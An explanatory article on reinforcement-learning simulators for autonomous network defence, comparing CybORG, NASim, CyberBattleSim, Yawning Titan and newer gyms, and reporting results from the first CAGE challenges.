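# Reinforcement-learning gyms for autonomous cyber defence and the CAGE challenges

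## How a defender learns inside a simulated network

Autonomous cyber defence uses software to respond to attacks on a computer network without waiting for a person's instructions. Most applications of AI in security only flag suspicious files or logins, and an analyst decides what to do about them. An autonomous defender would also act, for instance by killing a malicious process or wiping a machine and rebuilding it from a clean copy. The leading way to build such defenders is reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. The trials take place in a gym, a simulated environment with a standard interface through which the program acts, observes and receives its reward. The best-known gym for this purpose is CybORG (Cyber Operations Research Gym). A partnership of defence researchers from five countries has used it to run four public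 contests, the CAGE challenges (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation).

### Origins of the field

The partnership is The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), through which Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States share defence research. Its work on CAGE began at the start of 2020, according to *Python Developers to Support the Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD) Project* (2021), a call for programmers from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). Dstl wanted military platforms that could defend and repair themselves. Its Australian counterpart, the Defence Science and Technology Group (DST Group), wrote CybORG. In *CybORG* (2021), Standen, Lucas and colleagues at DST Group gave two reasons for wanting autonomous defence: security experts cannot cover every network, and they cannot reach some systems during an attack because communications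 are unreliable or the attacker has interfered with them.

Speed is another reason. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, opened a 2023 joint report with HermeticWiper, a program that disables computers by deleting the software they need to start up. Attackers released it in Ukraine on the eve of Russia's invasion in February 2022. Engineers analysed it within hours, but it was still disabling Ukrainian machines at least a month into the war.

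Reinforcement learning came late to cyber defence. In 2016, the year a program trained this way beat the world champion at Go, the US defence research agency DARPA staged a contest in which computers hacked and defended one another without human help, but machine learning played almost no part in it. As late as 2020, CSET and the Turing Institute found, an undergraduate's thesis project was among the most advanced tools of this kind online. Three gyms then appeared in 2021: CybORG, FARLAND (from the US National Security Agency and the research organisation MITRE) and CyberBattleSim, which Microsoft's *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021) introduced as an open-source research toolkit. Dstl later sponsored several more, and the US national laboratories Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest built their own. DARPA returned to the subject with *Cyber Agents for Security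 Testing and Learning Environments* (CASTLE), a programme to train defenders in realistic network environments.

The CAGE contests were also meant to recruit AI researchers from outside security. DST Group's *Call for Submissions* for the first challenge, in August 2021, invited them on the reasoning that the gym would handle the cyber elements for them.

### The learning loop

A gym separates the learning program from the simulation it acts in. The usual beginner's example is a cart with a pole balanced on it. The learning program sends "left" or "right", and the gym computes how the cart and pole move, then returns their new position and velocity along with a reward. This lets one person write the simulation without knowing machine learning and another train the program without knowing mechanics.

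At each step in a cyber gym, the defender receives an observation of the network and picks an action. The gym then computes the consequences and returns a new observation and a reward. The defender's rule for choosing actions is called its policy, and is usually a neural network. An episode is one run from a fresh network to a final step, after which the gym resets everything for the next episode.

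Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, a guide that grew out of a workshop with 25 specialists, set out the standard formal version. It is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP:

$$\mathcal{P} = (S, A, P, R, \Omega, O, \gamma)$$

Here $S$ is the set of states the network can be in and $A$ is the set of actions. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that state $s'$ follows when the defender takes action $a$ in state $s$. $R$ is the set of possible rewards and $\Omega$ is the set of possible observations, while $O(o \mid s, a)$ is the probability of observing $o$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. "Partially observable" means that the defender never sees the state itself, which would be impractical because a single workstation's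 disk may hold a terabyte.

What the defender tries to maximise is the discounted return, the sum of all later rewards with the distant ones scaled down:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k+1}$$

The best policy is the one with the highest expected return, $\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t]$. In an episode of fixed length, the sum stops at the last step. The choice of $\gamma$ matters because it sets how much later penalties count. A penalty with $k = 50$ keeps 61% of its weight if $\gamma$ is 0.99, but about half a percent if $\gamma$ is 0.9, so a defender trained with the lower value has almost no reason to prevent a disaster fifty steps away. A contest score is the undiscounted sum of an episode's rewards, averaged over many episodes.

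### Network defence in these terms

A cyber gym can have three kinds of agent. The defender (called "blue", following military usage) protects the network, and the attacker ("red") tries to take it over or disrupt it. Many gyms also simulate ordinary users ("green") trying to get their work done, because without them a defender might learn to secure the network by making it unusable. Only the defender is treated as the learner. Everything else, including the attacker, is part of the environment and is therefore covered by the transition probabilities $P$. Changing the attacker therefore changes the POMDP, and the best policy for one POMDP is not guaranteed to do well in another.

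*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail the second CAGE challenge's defensive actions, which are a typical set. *Monitor* scans the whole network for suspicious activity, and *Analyse* inspects one machine closely. Eight kinds of decoy service can slow an attacker down. *Remove* throws out an intruder who has broken into a machine, but fails if the intruder has gained full administrator ("root") access. *Restore* rebuilds the machine and always works, but incurs a penalty. Analyse, Remove, Restore and the eight decoys can each target any of 13 machines. Together with Monitor and a do-nothing action, that gives the defender 145 possible choices at every step.

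The attacker first finds the machines on a subnet, then the services running on one of them. It exploits a weakness there, gains root access, and finally disrupts the server that the factory in the scenario depends on. Much of what a defender has to learn is timing. For example, Remove, the less disruptive remedy, works only after the exploit and before the attacker gains root access.

The defender sees little of the network. In the same challenge, it receives 52 bits, four for each machine, according to *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026). Each machine's bits encode whether the attacker has just scanned or exploited it and how far the attacker seems to have got. In later gyms, the alerts are also unreliable. Singh, Rathbun and colleagues (2024) explain in *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* that an attacker in the fourth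 CAGE challenge can probe a machine's services in one step, with a 75% chance of raising an alert, or in three steps, with a 25% chance. The gym reports each alert only once, so a defender with no memory cannot tell an untouched machine from one that raised an alarm a few steps ago.

Rewards are mostly penalties, and in the second challenge the defender's score cannot exceed zero. The defender loses 0.1 points per step for each ordinary machine on which the attacker has root access (except one that the attacker holds from the start and cannot lose), 1 per step for each such server, 1 each time it uses the Restore action, and 10 each time the attacker disrupts the critical server.

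### Three machines, ten steps

A small example shows how reward values affect the defender's behaviour. Hicks and colleagues give an illustrative set: −2 when a machine is compromised, −1 for restoring one, and +0.1 for leaving the network alone. Suppose the defender receives the −2 at the end of every step for each machine the attacker holds. The network has three machines, an episode lasts ten steps, and the defender moves first in each step. The attacker takes the first machine in step 3, the second in step 5 and the third in step 7. It never retakes a machine that the defender has restored, and once it has lost all its machines it can take no more.

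| Defender | Machine-steps in the attacker's hands | Restores | Idle steps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restores the first machine in step 4 | 1 | 1 | 9 | −2.1 |
| Waits, then restores one machine a step from step 8 | 12 | 3 | 7 | −26.3 |
| Restores a machine every step, in rotation | 1 | 10 | 0 | −12.0 |
| Never acts | 18 | 0 | 10 | −35.0 |

The prompt defender loses 2 points for the one step the attacker held a machine and 1 for the rebuild, and gains 0.9 for its nine idle steps. A defender that waits four steps longer loses another 24 points, because the attacker has spread in the meantime and each compromised machine needs its own rebuild. Restoring constantly keeps the attacker out just as well as the prompt Restore but scores far worse. Even in an episode with no attack, a defender that did this would lose 10 points, while an idle defender would gain 1.

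The table assumes that the defender knows when the attacker has arrived. If it has only an alert, which may be false, it must weigh the risk of a needless Restore against that of ignoring a real intrusion. A needless Restore loses 1.1 points, including the missed bonus for idleness. Ignoring a real intrusion in step 4 loses at least 14, at 2 points for each of the seven steps that remain. Restoring in step 4 is therefore the better choice whenever the chance of a real intrusion exceeds about 8%. In the last step, only 2 points are at stake, so the threshold rises to 55%. These rewards unintentionally favour a defender that restores on weak evidence early in the episode but needs much stronger evidence at the end.

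In the second CAGE challenge, by contrast, an intruder on an ordinary machine loses the defender 0.1 points a step, so it takes ten steps to equal the 1-point penalty for a single Restore. An early Restore is worthwhile because it can prevent a 10-point penalty further down the attacker's path. The defender has to learn that connection across many steps in which little seems to happen.

### From experience to a policy

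An untrained defender acts roughly at random. Most of these projects train it with proximal policy optimization (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI, introduced the algorithm, and OpenAI adopted it as its default for reinforcement learning. PPO trains a policy network, which gives each action a probability, and a value network, which forecasts the return from the present situation. In each round, the algorithm runs the current policy for a while, often in several copies of the gym at once. It then subtracts the forecast from the rewards that followed each action to get the action's estimated advantage, $\hat{A}_t$. If the value network forecast −10 after the first alert in the example above, and a prompt Restore led to −0.4 over the rest of the episode, the advantage (leaving discounting aside) is +9.6, and PPO makes Restore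 more likely in that situation.

The danger is overdoing it. Several passes over the same batch of experience can push a policy much further than the batch justifies, and ruin it. PPO therefore maximises a clipped objective:

$$L(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy network's parameters and $\rho_t$ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a Restore that had a 10% chance before the round gains nothing further in the objective once its chance reaches 12%. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1. With clipping the average was 0.82. Without it the average was −0.39, worse than acting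 at random.

Large networks may need several defenders, each responsible for its own part. In multi-agent learning, the defenders typically share one reward but each sees only its own machines, and the formal model is a decentralised POMDP. A defender may then lose points for an intrusion on a subnet it can neither see nor act on, which makes it hard to learn which of its own actions helped. The other defenders are learning at the same time, so the environment each one faces keeps changing.

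Hierarchical learning instead splits the decision in two. A master policy chooses a sub-policy, which then picks the action. Some entrants in the second CAGE challenge trained one defender against each known attacker and added a selector that predicted which attacker was present. Singh and colleagues divided the work by task, with one sub-policy for investigating machines and another for recovering them, so the master policy does not have to choose among as many as 242 actions.

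### Simulation, emulation and the live network

Hicks and colleagues think the difficulty of turning the defence of a particular network into a learning task holds the field back more than algorithms such as PPO do. A good part of that difficulty is choosing what to train on.

A simulation only computes the effects of actions, while an emulation runs real operating systems and software on virtual machines or containers. CybORG's original design had both. Standen and colleagues built the simulation as a finite state machine, with a record of every computer's files, processes, users and connections, and rules for how each action changes that record if its preconditions hold. They defined each action twice, once as a change to the record and once as a command to execute on virtual machines in Amazon's cloud. Attackers in the emulator used real exploits, launched with Metasploit, a toolkit that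 professional penetration testers use.

Simulation is faster than using real machines, and training needs that speed. Oesch, Austria and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* that learning can take hundreds of thousands or even millions of episodes, each starting from a freshly reset network. CSET and the Turing Institute timed CybORG at 3.15 milliseconds a step on one processor. At that rate, a million episodes of 100 steps take under four days of simulator time. If resetting a set of real machines took ten minutes, a million resets would take 19 years.

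Training on a live network has problems besides the time it takes. Reinforcement learning depends on mistakes, and an untrained defender would constantly make them on a network that people rely on. It would rebuild servers during the working day and leave intruders alone. It would also need a steady supply of attacks to learn from, and the network's operators would have to let them succeed.

The defender learns in a simulator, and researchers may then test it in an emulator or on a small real network before trusting it further. Even this is expensive. DARPA's CASTLE programme assigns the simulation, the emulation and the agents to separate contractors. Roboticists call the difference between a simulator and the world the reality gap, and Standen and colleagues borrowed the term for cyber defence. Hicks and colleagues warn that the risk is greatest with crude simulators, because a defender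 can learn to score very well by exploiting quirks of the code and then behave unpredictably on real machines.

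## What the main simulators model and what they leave out

A defender can learn only about what its simulator models, so it can't learn to change passwords in a simulator that has none. Four simulators appear often in this research, and they model very different things. NASim and CyberBattleSim are gyms for training attackers, although other researchers later added a learning defender to CyberBattleSim. Yawning Titan is a gym for training defenders, and DST Group designed CybORG for both.

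### NASim and CyberBattleSim

*A simple and fast simulator for remote network pen-testing* (Schwartz, 2020) presents NASim (Network Attack Simulator) as a tool for penetration testing, in which experts break into a network with its owner's permission to find its weak points. In NASim, the learning program takes the role of the tester, and each machine has an address, an operating system, running services and processes, and firewall rules. Scenarios generally leave out services and processes that the attacker cannot exploit, which keeps the problem small, according to the NASim documentation page *Understanding Scenarios*.

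In NASim, vulnerabilities exist only as entries in the attacker's list of exploits. Each exploit works on a specific service and operating system, and has a cost, a probability of success and a level of access that it grants. In the documentation's example, an exploit for SSH (a remote-login service) on Windows costs 2 points, works 60% of the time and gives ordinary user access. An exploit for FTP (a file-transfer service) on Linux costs 1 point, works 90% of the time and gives root access. Other actions turn user access into root access, and scans cost 1 or 2 points each. Two target machines are worth 1,000 points each. Nothing in NASim detects or removes intruders.

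CyberBattleSim starts after the break-in, when the attacker already controls one machine. Each machine has named properties, such as its operating system, along with a value and a set of planted vulnerabilities. A vulnerability has a precondition, which is a logical formula about the machine's properties, and a probability of success. Exploiting it might reveal a password or the address of another machine, or give the attacker higher privileges. The attacker can attack the machine it is on, attack another remotely, or connect to one with a stolen password. It earns the value of each machine it captures. In Microsoft's capture-the-flag example, a perfect player needs about 20 actions to take the whole network, and people need about 50 on their first attempt.

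CyberBattleSim came with a defender that does not learn. It picks a machine at random and, with a preset probability, wipes and reinstalls it. *Unveiling the Black Box* (2025) points out that the rest of the defence is a fixed configuration of firewall rules, access controls and vulnerability placement.

### A defender for CyberBattleSim

Kunz, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents*, wrote a layer of code around CyberBattleSim so that defenders could train in it too. Their defender can reimage a machine (reset it, which removes the attacker), block or allow a type of traffic, and stop or start a service. It observes which machines the attacker has infected and the state of every firewall rule and service. Its reward at each step is the negative of the attacker's reward. If less than 60% of the network is available, the defender loses 5,000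 points and the episode ends, which discourages it from shutting everything down.

The test network had ten machines. A defender that chose its actions at random broke the availability rule after about 140 steps, in episodes that could last 2,000. Trained defenders did much better. One attacker scored about 321 on an undefended network, 127 against a defender trained against random attacks, and 99 against a defender trained alongside a learning attacker. The 95% confidence intervals on the last two figures are ±52 and ±23, so they overlap heavily. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a trained defender helps, but only weak evidence that joint training produces a better one.

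The availability rule also interfered with Kunz and colleagues' first attempt at joint training. The defender ended with a score of −6, close to the maximum of zero, but the attacker also scored only 6 on an undefended network, far less than an attacker choosing actions at random. Early in training, the defender had kept breaking the rule, which ended the episode before the attacker could learn anything. Kunz and colleagues then let episodes continue after the defender broke the rule, and the jointly trained attacker's score against its defender rose from 6 to 96.

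### Yawning Titan

Yawning Titan is the most abstract of the four. Andrew, Spillard and colleagues introduced it on behalf of Dstl and the Alan Turing Institute in *Developing Optimal Causal Cyber-Defence Agents via Cyber Security Simulation* (2022). Its network is a set of connected nodes of the same type, with no operating systems, services or users. Each node has a vulnerability score between 0 and 1, a flag for whether the defender has isolated it, and two flags for compromise. One records whether the node is compromised, and the other whether the defender knows it is.

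An attack on a neighbouring node succeeds or fails in a single step. If $s$ is the attacker's skill and $v$ is the node's vulnerability, the attack score is

$$AS = \frac{100\,s^2}{s + (1 - v)}$$

Yawning Titan draws a random number between 0 and 100, and the attack succeeds if the score is at least that high, so the score is the percentage chance of success. An attacker with a skill of 0.5 has a 25% chance against a node with a vulnerability of 0.5. Hardening the node completely, to a vulnerability of 0, lowers the chance only to about 17%, and an attacker with a skill of 1 would still succeed half the time, so hardening alone can't make a node safe. At a vulnerability of 1, the chance of success equals the attacker's skill, so an attacker with a skill of 1 always succeeds. The simulator also offers an optional guaranteed attack.

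The defender can scan for intrusions, reduce a node's vulnerability, remove the attacker from a node, reset a node to its initial state, deploy a deceptive node, isolate a node or reconnect it. The user can switch off any of these actions and sets the rewards. Andrew and colleagues penalised their defender both for compromised nodes and for its own interventions, because otherwise it could win by disconnecting every machine. According to the software's public page, Dstl's *YAWNING TITAN* (2022), only defenders can learn, and their opponents act with fixed probabilities.

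### CybORG

CybORG's record of each machine is far more detailed. Besides files, processes, users and connections, it includes the operating system's version and patches, the hardware architecture and the users' passwords. Standen and colleagues wanted this detail so that actions that would fail on a real system would also fail in the simulator. For example, an attack might require an open port and a guessable password.

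After each action, an agent receives a report on whether the action succeeded, failed or had an unknown result, along with whatever its tools could plausibly have revealed about each machine. Either the attacker or the defender can learn, but Standen and colleagues trained only an attacker in their first demonstration. It received a large reward for full control of an internal Windows server and smaller rewards for more limited access and for gathering information. The CAGE challenges later used the same framework to set learned defenders against scripted attackers.

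Much of the simulated detail never reaches those defenders. In the second CAGE challenge, the defender's observation has only four bits per machine. *The MAL Simulator* (Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues, 2026) reports that a defender in the fourth challenge can observe only whether a machine is running a malicious process and whether it has received a connection from an attacker. Yawning Titan's defender can observe only whether a machine is compromised. CybORG and Yawning Titan therefore differ less in what the defender can observe than in how much detail they record about the network.

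### One takeover in four simulators

The table shows how each simulator models an attacker who holds one machine and takes over a second. The example scenarios come from each simulator's documentation or founding paper, except for the defender's view in CybORG, which comes from the second CAGE challenge.

| Simulator | The attacker's moves | What changes in the simulation | What a defender sees |
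|---|---|---|---|
| NASim | Scans for a Windows machine running SSH, uses an exploit with a 60% chance of success, then raises its access to root | The attacker's access level on the machine | There is no defender |
| CyberBattleSim | Extracts a stored password from the first machine and connects to the second with it | The owner of the second machine | In the version by Kunz and colleagues, an updated list of infected machines |
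| Yawning Titan | Attacks a neighbouring node, with a 25% chance at middling skill and vulnerability | One compromise flag | The flag itself, or nothing until detection succeeds |
| CybORG | Routes its traffic through the first machine, scans the second and exploits a flaw in its file-sharing service | Sessions, processes and connections in the record | Four bits for the machine, showing recent activity and the apparent level of access |

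In NASim, the takeover deducts about 9 points from the attacker's score, while the machine may be worth 1,000. The four scans deduct 5 points, the exploit deducts 2 per attempt and needs 1.7 attempts on average, and the last step deducts 1. An attacker has little reason to limit its actions and no reason to avoid detection.

Yawning Titan models the takeover of a machine as a single event, so the defender can act before or after it but not partway through. In CybORG's demonstration scenario, by contrast, the shortest route to full control of the Windows server takes seven steps. A CAGE defender can learn to intervene between the exploit and root access.

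An administrator who discovered that a password had been stolen would change it. The defender that Kunz and colleagues added to CyberBattleSim can reinstall a machine or block a connection, but it has no action that changes a password.

### Two kinds of gap

Hicks and colleagues divide such shortcuts into a virtualisation gap and a modelling gap. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the virtual network, with its machines, users and attackers, and a real one. The modelling gap arises when a developer turns the network's activity into the time steps, observations, actions and rewards that reinforcement learning needs. A defender trained on a company's live network, with real staff and intruders, would have no virtualisation gap, but a developer would still have to decide what it observes, how often it acts and what counts as success.

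The workshop behind the framework took place online in November 2025. Participants from universities, companies and governments answered set questions on a shared whiteboard and then discussed them, and the organisers sorted the results into themes. The guidelines therefore rest on experience and cited research rather than new measurements. Because the organisers kept individual contributions anonymous, readers cannot tell how many participants shared a complaint or whether they had built the gym in question.

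### Machines, users and attackers

Yawning Titan represents each node's vulnerability as a single number. Andrew and colleagues give two examples of a node with high vulnerability: a computer without a firewall and a computer whose user has had no security training. A real defender would handle these very differently. CyberBattleSim models machines in more detail but doesn't simulate network traffic, so a defender can't detect an attack from unusual traffic. Microsoft acknowledged this as a significant limitation.

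NASim, CyberBattleSim and Yawning Titan also simplify how attacks succeed. The outcome depends largely on chance, and the attacker can try again. A Yawning Titan node with a 75% chance of resisting each attack will still be compromised within ten attempts about 94% of the time. Real exploits often fail for a lasting reason, such as a patch, so repeating them doesn't help. A defender trained only on chance outcomes will learn to act as if repeated attacks eventually succeed, even when they would not.

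CybORG's explicit preconditions avoid some of this, but the added detail introduces other errors. Standen and colleagues found that one attacker trained in the simulator skipped a routing step that the emulator required, probably because it had learned to rely on an artefact in the simulator's observations.

Simulators often leave out ordinary users. In *The Road Towards Autonomous Cybersecurity Agents*, Drašar, Ruman and colleagues (2023) identify only two kinds of actor in Yawning Titan, attackers and defenders. The defender therefore never faces a false alarm from an employee logging in at an odd hour, or complaints after isolating the payroll server. The multi-agent CyberBattleSim has the 60% availability rule in place of users, so the defender can keep up to 40% of the network's capacity offline without direct penalty, even if people urgently need it.

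The attackers also tend to be simple and predictable. *Less is more?* (2025) uses a Yawning Titan attacker that can only make a basic attack or do nothing, and that always enters at the same point on a network whose machines form a single line. Hicks and colleagues accept fixed attackers for early experiments and debugging. They think a gym with only fixed attackers will produce defenders that fail when the attacker changes, and they recommend attackers that vary, switch strategies or learn.

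### Time, observations, actions and rewards

In Yawning Titan, the attacker moves, then the defender, and then the simulator issues the reward. Real attackers and defenders do not take turns, and the order can greatly affect the score. For example, suppose an attacker compromises one machine per step and the defender always restores it at its next opportunity. The reward is −1 for each machine compromised at the end of a step, with no penalty for restoring. If the attacker moves first, the network is clean at the end of every step, and the defender scores a perfect 0 over 100 steps. If the defender moves first, one machine is always compromised at the end of the step, and the same defender scores −100. Hicks and colleagues advise developers who keep turn-taking to test how sensitive their trained policies are to it.

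Some simulators also simplify how long actions take. In Yawning Titan, resetting a node takes one turn, and so does attacking it. On a real network, a scan may take seconds while a rebuild takes much longer, and the attacker carries on in the meantime. CyberBattleSim is more realistic because reimaging a machine takes several steps. Fixed-length episodes are also unrealistic. Some intruders wait for months before doing any damage, and a defender trained only on episodes of up to a hundred steps has had no chance to learn about them.

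The list of infected machines in the multi-agent CyberBattleSim is an example of what the workshop's participants called "magic" observations. No sensor could supply it, and one that could would solve intrusion detection, which is much of the defender's job. Kunz and colleagues suspected that their defender's complete knowledge gave it an advantage. Hicks and colleagues also criticize observations that contain too little information. A defender that sees only four bits per machine cannot trace where a suspicious process came from, as a human analyst can by looking through logs.

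Whether a learned defender outperforms a handwritten rule can depend on how accurate the simulated alerts are. Nyberg and colleagues compared learned defenders with a handwritten rule in their own simulator, on models of a network with 37 virtual machines. The handwritten rule was the most efficient when every alert was correct and none was missing. When they added false alerts and removed some real ones, one of the learned defenders had the lowest costs.

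Simulated actions can be equally unrealistic. Yawning Titan's defender can reduce a node's vulnerability in a single turn. Going by Andrew and colleagues' examples, that could mean installing a firewall or giving an employee security training. Finer-grained actions would fix this but give the agent more choices, which makes learning harder. Many actions in a cyber gym also make no sense at a given moment, such as reimaging a machine that is already offline. Hicks and colleagues recommend hiding these from the agent. In Kunz and colleagues' training runs, which left invalid actions available, an attacker that lost a point for each one stopped trying to move through the network and scored 0. When invalid actions brought neither penalty nor reward, it scored 359.

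Rewards depend on someone's judgement of what matters. In the second CAGE challenge, the penalty is 1 point for restoring either an employee's workstation or a server, although taking a server offline would usually disrupt many more people. Hicks and colleagues warn against treating the two as equivalent. In a Yawning Titan experiment in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), hardening a machine carries no penalty, so it is always better than waiting, and the researchers removed the do-nothing action as pointless. On a real network, updates cause restarts and sometimes break things, so leaving a machine alone is often the right decision.

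### The case for simple simulators

Andrew and colleagues deliberately left operating systems and passwords out of Yawning Titan so that a researcher could connect a new decision-making method and try it quickly on modest hardware. They compared Yawning Titan with FARLAND, which combines simulation with emulation, and argued that FARLAND's greater realism hinders basic research on algorithms.

Speed was also the reason Kunz and colleagues chose CyberBattleSim, because they wanted to compare many combinations of attackers and defenders. In CyGIL, a gym that runs real attack tools on an emulated network, a single training run on a small network had taken several days.

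Simple simulators also give researchers control over their experiments. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* sets up Yawning Titan with a line of machines, a fixed point of entry and attacks that never fail, to minimise random variation and mistakes in the code. If performance then changes with the reward function, there are few other explanations. The same result would be much harder to interpret with a large network, several kinds of attack and unreliable alerts. Microsoft also argued that simplicity makes CyberBattleSim safer, because its attackers are too abstract for anyone to use against a real network.

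Hicks and colleagues partly agree, and advise starting with the smallest problem that keeps the essential decisions, then adding realism. They are more doubtful about purpose-built simulators of middling detail, which can be needlessly complicated and still fail to behave like a real network. They think it is important to check simulators against real software at every level of detail, because a developer may have misunderstood which details matter. Drašar and colleagues propose matching a simulation's detail to the detail of the agents' actions. For example, recording every file adds little if the only remedy is to rebuild the whole machine.

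How much simplification these arguments justify depends on the claim. A researcher can test whether one reward function trains defenders more reliably than another without simulating passwords or user accounts. Showing that the resulting defender could protect a hospital's network would require much more than such a simulator provides.

### Newer gyms

Several later gyms each try to remove particular shortcuts. Dstl's PrimAITE addresses the lack of users. A scenario can specify which machines need to exchange information, and each machine can have a "pattern of life", a script of normal or hostile activity that replaces separate user and attacker agents. A defender that cuts off an intruder may therefore also cut off traffic the organisation needs. Hicks and colleagues think this approach could in principle provide a wide range of training scenarios, if someone can produce enough realistic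 scripts.

Cyberwheel, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, grew out of frustration with CybORG. Its authors had tried to extend the version from the second CAGE challenge, and Hicks and colleagues list the six problems they reported:

- Users could not easily change the layout of the network.
- The attacker's behaviour was inadequate.
- There was no emulator.
- There were no tools for visualising what happened.
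- The design of the observations scaled poorly to larger networks.
- The code contained parts that did nothing.

The complaint about the emulator concerns the public CAGE releases, which did not include the one Standen and colleagues had described in 2021. The complaint about observations is more fundamental. If a policy takes a fixed-length list of numbers with a set place for each machine, adding a machine changes the length of the list, and the policy can no longer accept it as input.

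In *Towards a High Fidelity Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents*, Oesch, Chaulagain and colleagues (2024) objected that existing simulators take observations straight from the state of the network, so the defender has to act as a detector too. Cyberwheel addresses this mainly with a layer of simulated detectors. Every attack produces a basic alert with its source, target and technique. The detectors then pass the alert on, distort it or drop it, and can also raise false alerts. In one of the paper's examples, malware on machine A exploits machine B, but one detector raises no alert and another reports an attack on machine C.

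Oesch and colleagues based Cyberwheel's attacks on Atomic Red Team, a public library of attack techniques and the commands for carrying them out. The simulated attacker chooses a technique that suits the target's operating system and known flaws, but it works through the stages of an attack in a set order. Oesch and colleagues left attackers that learn to future work. Nyberg and colleagues considered using Cyberwheel but decided against it, partly because it had no interface for custom attackers. They also found that its defender could only add and remove decoys, although Oesch and colleagues had listed isolating and restoring machines among its actions.

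Nyberg and colleagues built the MAL Simulator, named after the Meta Attack Language. Users define the types of machine, attack and defence in that language, so they can adapt the simulator to a cloud service or a factory without rewriting its code. Both attackers and defenders can learn in it. Defences can block further attacks but cannot undo steps the attacker has already completed, a simplification that strongly favours the attacker.

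*NetForge RL* (Jankowski, 2026), the most recent of these gyms, models time and observations in the most detail. It replaces the compromise flags with simulated Windows event logs, such as records of failed logins and new processes. The simulator mixes in logs from harmless activity and converts the text into a list of 128 numbers for the defender. Actions also take time. An exploit that starts at step 0 and lasts five steps will fail if the defender begins isolating the target at step 2, because isolation takes only one step. But the defender cannot see the exploit in progress, so it has to infer the danger from earlier signs such as scanning.

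Jankowski tested a simple rule-based defender on six tasks scored from 0 to 1. Its score dropped to 0.50 when the one true alert appeared among equally severe false ones, and to 0.79 when the logs arrived late. Neither weakness would show up in a gym with instant and perfect alerts.

This realism makes the simulation slower. The full version of NetForge RL runs about 144 steps a second on a laptop-class processor, so a million episodes of 100 steps would take eight days. Jankowski also wrote a stripped-down version that runs 250,000 steps a second and would finish in under seven minutes. It is faster because it runs thousands of copies of the network at once and replaces the logs with a single alert number for each machine. The observations are so different that a defender trained in the fast version cannot be used in the full one.

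NetForge RL also keeps some of the old shortcuts. An exploit still succeeds with a fixed probability that depends on the flaw's severity rating. The harmless logs come from simple templates, and a defender could partly tell them from hostile ones by vocabulary alone. Jankowski has not yet compared the simulator's behaviour with logs from a real network or with a live attack exercise.

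## Results of the first three CAGE challenges, 2021 to 2023

TTCP ran the first three CAGE challenges between August 2021 and February 2023. The organisers released the attackers' code with each simulator, so entrants could train their defenders against the same programs used in the evaluation. The dates in the table come from DST Group's calls for submissions. TTCP named winners for the first two challenges but not for the third, so for that one the last column gives the leader of the ranking in July 2023.

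| | CAGE 1 | CAGE 2 | CAGE 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open for entries | August 2021 to February 2022 | April to July 2022 | September 2022 to January 2023 |
| Network | 13 machines in three subnets | The same layout | 18 drones linked by radio |
| Defenders | One | One, with 145 actions | One per drone, with 56 actions each |
| Attackers | Two scripts and an idle one | The same three | Malware that switches among six strategies |
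| Steps per episode | 30, 50 or 100 | 30, 50 or 100 | Up to 500 |
| Top entry | Mindrake (learned) | CardiffUni (learned, with some hand-written rules) | Canaries and Whistles (hand-written) |

### CAGE 1: a controller and two specialists

The first challenge has three scripted attackers. B-line knows the layout of the network in advance and takes a nearly optimal route to the operational server, the most important machine. Meander starts without this knowledge, so it scans for vulnerable machines and spreads gradually from subnet to subnet. Sleep does nothing, which tests whether a defender avoids unnecessary action. Every episode begins with the attacker in control of one employee's computer, and the defender cannot remove the attacker from that computer.

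The defender can use Monitor, Analyse, Remove and Restore, with the same penalties as in CAGE 2. In November 2021 the organisers added a Misinform action, which sets up decoys.

The organisers ran each entry for 1,000 episodes against each attacker at each of the three lengths, then averaged the nine scores. They received only four novel submissions, according to DST Group. Team Mindrake, from the Alan Turing Institute and Imperial College London, won. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (Foley and Highnam, 2024) describes the winning design, which the team had first presented in 2022.

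Mindrake used PPO to train one specialist policy against B-line and another against Meander. During training, it added a "curiosity" bonus, an extra reward for actions whose results the program cannot yet predict. The bonus encourages a defender to try unfamiliar actions, and it made nearly a twofold difference to the B-line specialist's score. The team then used reinforcement learning to train a controller in episodes with a randomly chosen attacker. At each step, the controller picks a specialist, which then picks the action.

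Over 100 steps, Mindrake's entry scored −8.09 against B-line and −4.58 against Meander. It scored a perfect 0 against Sleep at every episode length, and its average over the nine conditions was −2.77. Foley and Highnam conclude that on average the attacker never disrupted the operational server, since a single disruption deducts 10 points. The averages don't quite establish this, because a mean of −8.09 could include a minority of episodes with disruptions.

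In a separate evaluation, the team tested how much the controller contributed:

| Defender | Score against B-line | Score against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| B-line specialist alone | −10.80 | −61.05 |
| Meander specialist alone | −38.52 | −7.06 |
| Trained controller with both specialists | −11.01 | −5.84 |
| Controller told which attacker is present | −10.70 | −6.12 |
| Random choice of specialist | −41.68 | −33.52 |

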